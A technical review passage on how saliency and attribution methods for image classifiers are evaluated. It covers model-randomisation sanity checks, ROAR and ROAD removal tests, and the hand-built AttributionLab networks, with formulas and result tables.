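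Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. The third compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. The fourth, structural similarity (SSIM), compared brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. All four give 1 for identical maps, and all came within 0.005 of zero for gradient or IG maps compared with random noise.

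The companion test shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training images. It had memorised the labels and could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the two sets of maps look alike, they cannot explain what the network learned about the relation between images and labels.

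### Which maps changed

The weight test used Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The label test used only the small networks.

| Method | After resetting the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more broken-up regions |
| IG, input times gradient | Signs scrambled, outline of the object still visible | Much the same |
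| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, but most of the digit still scored positive |

Guided Grad-CAM, which had nearly tied with IBA in the degradation test, also produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays and for the same network with completely random weights.

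Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network, with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum, to explain why gradient maps resemble the output of edge detectors. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the neighbouring units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes. This happens for random filters as well as trained ones.

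The outline in IG maps has a different cause. With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a black background stays blank for the random network too. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high. IG therefore passes the test only if the tester keeps the signs.

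Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but by SSIM the two methods' maps for Inception v3 stayed about equally close to their originals.

### The run that included IBA

Schulz and colleagues applied the weight test to 200 ImageNet images. Randomising the final layer's weights alone lowered the average SSIM of the IBA maps by about 0.4. The drop was larger for IG and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Its maps and those from guided backpropagation stayed similar to the originals even after a large part of the network was randomised.

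Randomising the weights tended to reverse the sign of the whole LRP map, so Schulz and colleagues compared both the new map and its negative with the original and kept the higher similarity. This is reasonable for judging which regions stand out, but a map that swaps the evidence for and against a class counts as unchanged.

Some of the similarity that remains in IBA's maps is expected, because resetting the last layer doesn't change the activations in the earlier layer where IBA adds its noise. The map's values, in bits, depend on those activations as well as on λ, so unusual activations would stand out even if λ were the same everywhere.

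The CLIP version, M2IB, fits this account. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* reports that, with noise in the ninth layer, resetting that layer and earlier ones seemed to alter the maps more than resetting later ones. InputIBA's maps also changed when Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 images.

### What the test does to other information scores

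A score I(Xᵢ;Y) computed from the data and the true labels does not use the network, so resetting the weights cannot change it and it always fails the weight test. It passes the label test because shuffling the labels reduces the mutual information to roughly zero. This behaviour is appropriate for a measure of the data, but not for an explanation of a particular model.

Methods that train a second network need to retrain it each time the classifier's weights are randomised. L2X's selector receives only the input, so without retraining it would choose the same features however much the classifier had changed. Schulz and colleagues did not retrain their Readout Bottleneck, and they caution that its results therefore mean little.

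A score computed from the model's own output can pass the randomisation test and still be highest for a feature the model doesn't use. The three-feature model f = X₁ − X₂ had single-feature scores of (0.5, 0, 1), with the highest for the unused X₃. Suppose a reset changes the model's coefficients to 0.5, 0.2 and −1. The four rows then produce four different outputs (0, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.2), so the output identifies the row, and each feature's score equals its own entropy, giving (1.5, 1, 1). These differ from the original scores, so the method passes.

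A different replacement model would have revealed the problem. If the new model returns X₃, its outputs on the four rows are the same as before, and the information scores stay at (0.5, 0, 1), while saliency changes from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Random weights will almost never produce such a model, so the standard test misses the one kind of change that doesn't affect the information scores.

### The choice of task

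Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images themselves can make the maps for trained and random networks look alike. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a faithful map for a random network might too. In that case, similar maps are not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs with one centred object may cause a milder form of the same problem.

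They built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image, while a random network should not favour that part. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label came from whichever photograph belonged to a particular group of five classes, so the other was irrelevant. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation also gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks when the task was to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing.

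So guided backpropagation depends on the weights, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps instead of similarity scores, but the difference between one highlighted photograph and two is easy to see. Their objection is less convincing for the bone X-rays. Two faithful maps might share an outline because there is only one object to highlight, but a trained network and a random one are unlikely to rely on the same pixels in nearly the same proportions.

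Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggested comparing methods on tasks designed so that the tester knows which region is relevant.

### Noisy maps and layers left intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in weight-randomisation tests. But when Binder and colleagues replaced parts of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches, those two methods predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient, input times gradient or IG.

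One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which the test treats as the best result. Gradients in deep networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, and averaging them, as IG and SmoothGrad do, removes only part of this. The larger drops for IG and SmoothGrad in the IBA comparison may therefore reflect noisier maps, and they don't show that either method explains the network better than IBA.

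Resetting from the top down causes a second problem, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If their output doesn't depend on a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after the reset. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. If 100 activations are ten times as large as another 100, and all of them get random weights with mean zero, Binder and colleagues' formula gives about a 3% chance that the weighted sum of the small ones matches or exceeds that of the large ones when the latter is positive.

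Some networks, such as ResNets, are also stabilised by skip connections, which carry signals around each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so an attribution map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

They conclude that the test can show whether resetting affects a map, but that the size of the effect shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but the second argument does not cover a complete reset, because no trained layer is left to preserve anything. Random filters still transmit edges, so some resemblance between the maps is legitimate even then, but near-identical maps are still a bad sign.

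### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair both faults. Their Smooth version resets layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. This raised the similarity scores most for gradient methods, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging removes only a little of the noise.

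The Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It resets the whole network and computes

(ξ(new map) − ξ(original map)) / ξ(original map)

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. A random network should have less definite reasons for its output, so its map should be less orderly and the result positive. A method that ignores the weights gets exactly zero.

This measure avoids the bias of SSIM, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If a reset moved the highlighted area from a dog to the grass and kept the same values, the result would also be zero.

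The rankings of ten methods changed considerably between the original test and the Efficient version, with guided backpropagation moving above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Random scores, included as a lower limit, ranked lower in the Efficient version than in the original but still sometimes beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Every real method's maps changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so all of them passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

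Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. The original test did not score best of the three versions in any of the 16 settings, though many of the differences were small. The highest score for any version was 0.74 out of a possible 1.

### How researchers used the test in 2025 and 2026

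The test remains common, but its procedure varies so much between papers that their results are not comparable. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows top-down resetting on one photograph of a sea lion. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) resets layers top-down, bottom-up and one at a time, and reports rank correlations. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite and aerial images, uses the Efficient version. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change on 32 images.

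The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after a complete reset of a vision transformer's weights, its built-in attribution map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. IG had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628.

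*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar disagreement for a variant of LRP. After VGG-16's final layers were reset, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. The paper acknowledges the criticism of top-down resetting and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but still treats the low similarities of its other two methods as evidence that those methods reflect the model's actual decision process.

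*GNN-VIEW* (2026) has one of the better designs. It tests explanations of a weather model by replacing all the weights at once with random numbers, using five different sets. It also compares the explanation maps of both the trained and the random model with the input, which would reveal a method that merely copies the input. IG and input times gradient both did well on 50 random forecasts and on the 50 with the largest errors.

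Some papers still conclude too much from a pass on this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from low similarity after a reset that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But suppose a method seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and prints the output as a heatmap. The heatmap contains no information about which pixels the network uses, yet resetting any layer changes it so completely that the similarity is near zero, and the method passes as well as any could. A pass therefore shows only that the map depends on the weights.

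## Removing pixels and retraining: ROAR and ROAD

Removal tests check whether the pixels that a heatmap highlights matter to the prediction, by covering them and measuring how the output changes. But covering pixels also makes an image unlike the training images, which can itself change the output. Two widely used tests try to address this problem. ROAR retrains the network on covered images, and ROAD fills in the covered pixels less conspicuously.

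### Insertion and deletion curves

To plot a deletion curve, the tester starts with the full image and replaces pixels with a fill value, such as black, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, recording the class probability at each step. An insertion curve starts with an image that is all fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the curve. A good attribution map gives a small area for deletion, because the probability falls early, and a large area for insertion, because it rises early.

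Part of a fall in the output may come from the unfamiliar look of the masked image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this part can be large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs masked the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

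The fill value also affects which method ranks best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of fill, and the deletion ranking changed a great deal with the fill. They proved that the best method depends on the fill even for linear models. Each method does best when the test removes features in the way the method assumes. For example, with f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ ranks first, as it does in input times gradient and in IG with a zero baseline. If the tester instead adds equal amounts of noise to the features, x₁ moves the output three times as much as x₂, which matches the saliency ranking.

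Insertion rankings were more stable because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data, judging by the network's activations. The insertion curve starts from pure fill, so a method can score well just by quickly making the image resemble the training data again. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images still close to the training data.

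Realistic fills have a different weakness. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and some of that snow is removed, an image generator will fill the gap with more snow, and the classifier's output will hardly change. Picard and colleagues instead propose optimising a separate fill image for each network to bring the activations before its last layer to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which makes the result less dependent on any one fill but hides any disagreement between them.

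*Beyond Output Faithfulness* points out that even when the fill causes no such trouble, the curves measure only the output. A network may reach the same output on a masked image through different internal computations.

### Retraining on masked images

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the test that Hooker and colleagues proposed to control for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
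2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. A lower accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

Hooker et al. first tested ROAR on an artificial table with 16 columns, four of which carried information about the label. They removed the other 12 columns first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the removed columns had been informative. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began removing the informative columns.

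In this demonstration, all 16 columns share a noise term, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative columns to cancel it, just as f = X₁ − X₂ used X₂. Those columns are suppressors, so the fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected the original model's use of them. ROAR better showed where the information was in the data, but not which columns the model used.

The main experiment used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each combination of dataset, attribution method and share of pixels. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives accuracy in per cent when a tenth of the pixels remain.

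| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| IG | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| SmoothGrad on IG | 64.5 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on IG | 14.9 | 55.9 | 27.8 | 72.9 |
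| VarGrad on IG | 16.4 | 55.2 | 25.2 | 73.7 |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than a random ranking when the top-ranked pixels were removed. The gradient and IG did worse than random, and averaging noisy IG maps with plain SmoothGrad did worse still. Results on ImageNet were similar. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy was 63.5% for a random ranking, 66.8% for the gradient and 68.2% for IG, but 10.4% for VarGrad applied to the gradient.

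The columns for kept pixels almost reverse this ranking, with SmoothGrad on IG first and IG easily beating a random choice. On Birdsnap, a network could reach about 65% accuracy from either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels, against 38% from a random tenth, so the lowest-scored pixels were still useful.

### Negative scores

One reason is that ROAR ranks signed scores, so pixels with large negative scores come last and stay in the image, even though they count strongly against the class. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which removes their sign, brought the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation to slightly better than random.

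Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, proved that removal can make such pixels more informative. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cars and half show trucks, with wheels visible in 40% of the car photographs and 80% of the truck photographs. Visible wheels are then evidence for "truck" and against "car", and they carry 0.12 bits of information about the class. ROAR deletes the wheels from the trucks, where their score is positive, and leaves them on the cars, where it is negative. Wheels now appear only in car photographs, and the information they carry doubles to 0.24 bits.

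Cai and colleagues' remedy is to keep the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR, but IG came first on every dataset when the top pixels were kept. They count this as a success because theory favours IG, which is somewhat circular when the test is meant to show how good IG is. Their fastest version adjusts only the network's last layer and takes about a hundredth of the time. In that version, IG's rankings on ImageNet for a transformer, SwinT, were almost indistinguishable from random ones. This result is better evidence for the test because it shows that IG can fail it.

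### What the mask reveals

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) used information theory to separate this effect from that of the pixel values.

Let C be the true class, M the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the image after filling. The accuracy that retraining can reach depends on I(x′;C), the information about the class that remains in the image. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy satisfies

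(1 + I(x′;C))/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I(x′;C))

where H₂⁻¹(h) is the probability of at least one half at which a biased coin has an entropy of h bits. If 0.5 bits remain, for instance, the best accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

The next step is to count the information that x′ and M jointly carry about C in two different orders:

I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) = I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′)

Rearranging this gives

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

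The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who already had the filled image. If the fill is a recognisable colour, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and all the information the mask provides counts towards the result.

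Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose a white object covers one half of an otherwise black image and is equally likely to be on either side. A perfect attribution map highlights the object, and the tester removes it.

| Fill | Pictures after removal | Values | Mask | Mask given the picture | Information left | Best accuracy |
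|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Grey on the left or on the right | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit | 100% |
| Black | Always entirely black | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits | 50% |

The perfect map gets the worst possible ROAR score when the removed pixels are filled with grey, because the grey half shows where the object was, and the best possible score when they are filled with black. This leak resembles the way L2X's selector encodes the class, except that here the mask is not trained to carry it.

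When the tester removes the lowest-scored pixels first, leaks raise a method's score instead of lowering it. A meaningless map could give the lowest scores to pixels at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network would classify every image correctly from the location of the removed pixels, and the map would get a perfect score.

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks carry on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad on IG, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified the pixels filled with the mean colour almost perfectly. ROAR results with this fill may therefore depend as much on the shape of the removed area as on the pixels that remain.

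### Filling the gaps less visibly

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses a fill that is harder to spot. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the four direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)/12

When adjacent pixels are missing, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation. They also tried a generative network, which hid the mask better but took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added new patterns to an animal.

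The ROAD paper compared how each version of the test ranked eight attribution methods based on IG or guided backpropagation. The table gives the rank correlations between versions.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed fill | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, fixed fill | Food-101, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
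| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the linear fill made the rankings from the two removal orders agree fairly well. It also meant that retraining barely changed the rankings, so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one attribution method took 33.3 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

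The Food-101 results support dropping the retraining, but not the claim that the two removal orders agree. Without retraining, which is how people use ROAD, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.32 with the fixed fill to −0.03 with the linear one. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves were so close together that small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones. *H-Sets* (2026) nevertheless removes only the highest-scored pixels, on the grounds that both orders give the same results, but reporting both would be safer.

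### Does retraining favour information scores?

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to judge the test, describing how much a whole masked image reveals about its class. They don't use it to score individual pixels. Their analysis also shows that a method scores best on ROAR by removing as much information about the class as possible, and best on the reverse test by keeping as much as possible. The reverse test's objective is nearly the same as L2X's, except that it uses the true label instead of the classifier's output.

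In the three-feature example, the model f = X₁ − X₂ recovers the signal S from X₁ = S + N and X₂ = N, and ignores X₃ = S. Saliency correctly gives the features scores of (1, 1, 0), whereas single-feature information gives (0.5, 0, 1) if S is the label.

| Test | Saliency | Single-feature information |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top two columns and retrain (lower is better) | X₃ remains, 100% accuracy | X₂ remains, 50% accuracy |
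| Keep the top column and retrain (higher is better) | X₁ or X₂ remains, 75% or 50% | X₃ remains, 100% |
| Replace the top column with its mean, original model | Output changes | Output stays the same |

The information scores do better on both retraining tests, although they rank X₃ first and the original model never uses that column. The test on the original model gives the correct order. Retraining tests measure what a new model could learn from the data, and a new model can use X₃, so these tests favour scores that maximise information. They can also favour encoding, since Puli and colleagues proved that a selector that encodes the label can get a top score on ROAR.

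ROAD without retraining tests the original model, but redundancy can still distort its results. In this table, X₁ equals X₂ + X₃, so a perfect fill would restore its exact value, and removing X₁ would appear to have no effect. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a similar problem in satellite and aerial photographs, where removing some pixels of a large uniform area hardly changes the prediction.

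Information bottleneck methods did well when Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Accuracy with IG, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. IBA and InputIBA were clearly better, but so were Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which don't measure information. Those two had a slight lead over InputIBA, which disappeared when InputIBA's maps were smoothed.

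Song, Cha and Seo tested the effect of smoothness directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026). Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

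Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score even if the score is sound, because averaging neighbouring attributions can remove noise and rank the pixels better without adding information. A comparison of two random masks is stronger evidence against the score. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither mask depends on the model, so a method can get a better ROAR score simply by removing pixels in blocks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

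### Maps that fool the metrics

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested several metrics on deliberately useless maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One map was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, wrongly gave this map a good score. Multiplying by the map only halves the brightness, so the network still recognises most of the picture. ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures, also wrongly scored the map well.

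The useless maps got low ROAD scores on all four networks tested. Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the highest-scored and once starting with the lowest-scored. They computed ROAD as the class probability after removing the lowest-scored pixels minus the class probability after removing the highest-scored. A map that ranks pixels in an order unrelated to the network should score about zero.

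ROAD considers only how the scores rank the pixels. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three pixels get the same result as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, although the first set implies that two pixels matter and the second only one. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore propose ARCC, the harmonic mean of ROAD and two measures that depend on the values. One is higher for maps with a small total score. The other multiplies the image by its map, computes a new map from the result, and measures how similar the two maps are. In their tests on artificial images, ARCC agreed with the ground truth at least as well as ROAD did.

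ARCC rewards small maps, which suits those images because only a small shape determines the class. If a network recognises a forest from texture across the whole photograph, a faithful map would have high scores almost everywhere, and ARCC would penalise it for its size.

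## Networks with weights set by hand: AttributionLab

For ground truth, Domeniconi and colleagues used artificial images of circles, squares and triangles on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They took the shape's pixels as the correct answer, reasoning that a network has no reason to use a background that doesn't predict the class. Many benchmarks with artificial data rely on a similar assumption, that a trained network uses all of the planted features and nothing else. AttributionLab avoids this assumption by setting the network's weights by hand.

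### Planted features that a network can do without

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a small example of how the assumption can fail. (Zhang and Li had also worked on InputIBA.) They trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. When they tested it on the central and edge objects separately, it still classified both images correctly from the edge objects, but only one from the central objects. A benchmark that counted both objects as the correct answer would have penalised an attribution map for highlighting only the edge object, even if that map was faithful.

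Training on two images does little to make a network learn more than one clue, so the example shows what can happen but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network ignored the central objects completely, which goes slightly too far, because those objects may have affected the output too weakly to decide the class.

The same doubt applies to larger benchmarks. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a software package for testing attribution methods. One of its tests uses networks trained on images in which every shape appears equally often on every textured background. IG placed 95% of its attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. Either IG misplaced the rest or the transformer really used the background, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. For tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) takes its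 ground truth from the formula that produced the labels. The trained networks misclassify between 8% and 16% of the test rows, so they may not have learned the formula exactly, although *AGOP-IxG* leaves those rows out of its scores.

### A network that counts colours

Each image in the main AttributionLab task has four patches on a dark grey background. Every patch has its own colour, but about half of its pixels, chosen at random, have the background colour. The class is the patch colour with the most pixels. The network first detects the colours and then counts the pixels of each. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and it classifies every image correctly.

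The colour detector consists of ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. For a whole number x, the expression

T_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Two of these make a unit that responds only to the number N:

E_N(x) = ReLU(T_(N−1)(x) − T_N(x))

A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

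C(r, g, b) = ReLU(E_R(r) + E_G(g) + E_B(b) − 2)

For example, when the detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) receives a pixel of exactly that colour, the green value is 127, so T_126 is 1, T_127 is 0, and E_127 is 1. The red and blue values match too, so C = ReLU(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1 and the network counts the pixel. If the green value were 128, T_126 and T_127 would both be 1 and E_127 would be 0, so C = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 − 2) = 0 and the network wouldn't count the pixel as orange.

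The last step turns the four counts into probabilities that add up to 1, so a pixel of one colour lowers the probabilities of the other three. The ground truth is therefore 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background.

Those zeros depend on the choice of baseline. A zero means that the pixel adds nothing compared with the background colour. Strictly, the network still uses every pixel, because painting a background pixel orange would add one to the orange count.

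Zhang and colleagues also gave the network a deliberate fault, which they can switch on or off. Extra channels activate at any pixel whose colour is neither a target colour nor the background colour, and they feed into the counting layers at random. The network then gives erratic outputs for unfamiliar colours, much as trained networks can for unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues call this the unseen data effect.

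### Precision, recall and the pass mark

They compare an attribution map with the ground truth by precision and recall. Let aⱼ be the score of pixel j, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let gⱼ be its ground truth:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on used pixels. Recall drops when used pixels get low scores. Suppose the first two of four pixels are used and a map gives the scores 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. The precision is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, the recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and F1 is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues compute the three measures for positive evidence, for negative evidence, and for both together, ignoring sign.

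A method passes on a network if its F1 is at least 0.5. It is faithful for a whole class of networks only if it passes on all of them. This is impossible to show in practice, but a single failure is enough to refute it.

A map that scored every pixel 1 would pass whenever the used pixels covered at least a third of the image, even though it wouldn't distinguish them from the rest. A map that gave 0 to the background, 1 to one of 1,000 used pixels and 0.1 to the other 999 would fail with an F1 of only 0.18, although it would separate used from unused pixels perfectly.

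### Which methods passed

IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which looks almost black. With the true colour as its baseline, IG necessarily gives background pixels a score of zero. With a black baseline, it gave them positive and negative scores more or less at random. These scores were not exactly wrong, because black is an unseen colour for this network and changing a pixel from black to the background colour does change the output. IG passed when its baseline represented absence in the same way as the ground truth, and nobody knows which baseline would do that for a photograph.

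Occlusion also improved with the true colour, but less completely, because its sliding window covered used and unused pixels together.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, was good at finding the pixels the network used when the signs of its attributions were ignored. But it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour, so it did badly when positive and negative evidence were assessed separately.

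LIME's results depended on how it divided the image into superpixels. Two standard segmentation algorithms gave noticeably different scores, and the Segment Anything Model, a newer neural network, did much better than either. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same attribution, so the superpixels limit how precise it can be.

Grad-CAM and IBA both passed the test for positive evidence, and IBA was the more faithful of the two. However, Zhang and colleagues scored IBA against a smoothed version of the ground truth, to allow for the way it enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the image. Half the pixels in each patch are background, so a map that highlights a whole patch evenly has a precision of only about 0.5 against the exact ground truth. IBA's pass is therefore evidence that it finds the right patch, but not that it finds the right pixels inside it.

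IBA's scores are never negative, so its rank depends heavily on whether evidence against the class is counted. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 8, with a black baseline for IG. The first two columns rank them by F1, and the others by removal tests.

| Method | Positive evidence | Evidence of either sign | Insertion, fault on | Insertion, fault off | Deletion, on or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
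| LIME | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IG | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

IBA ranks second for positive evidence and last when the pixels of competing colours also count. Grad-CAM ranks last for positive evidence, so its pass means little.

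IBA did worse on another hand-built network, which counts the white pixels in an image and returns that count modulo 30. There it beat only random scores and a constant map, while IG, DeepSHAP and LRP were nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's cross-entropy loss suits classification better than regression.

### Checking the removal tests

A network with known ground truth can also test the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the eight methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, and then compared each ranking with the one by F1. They report these rank correlations:

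| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unseen colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
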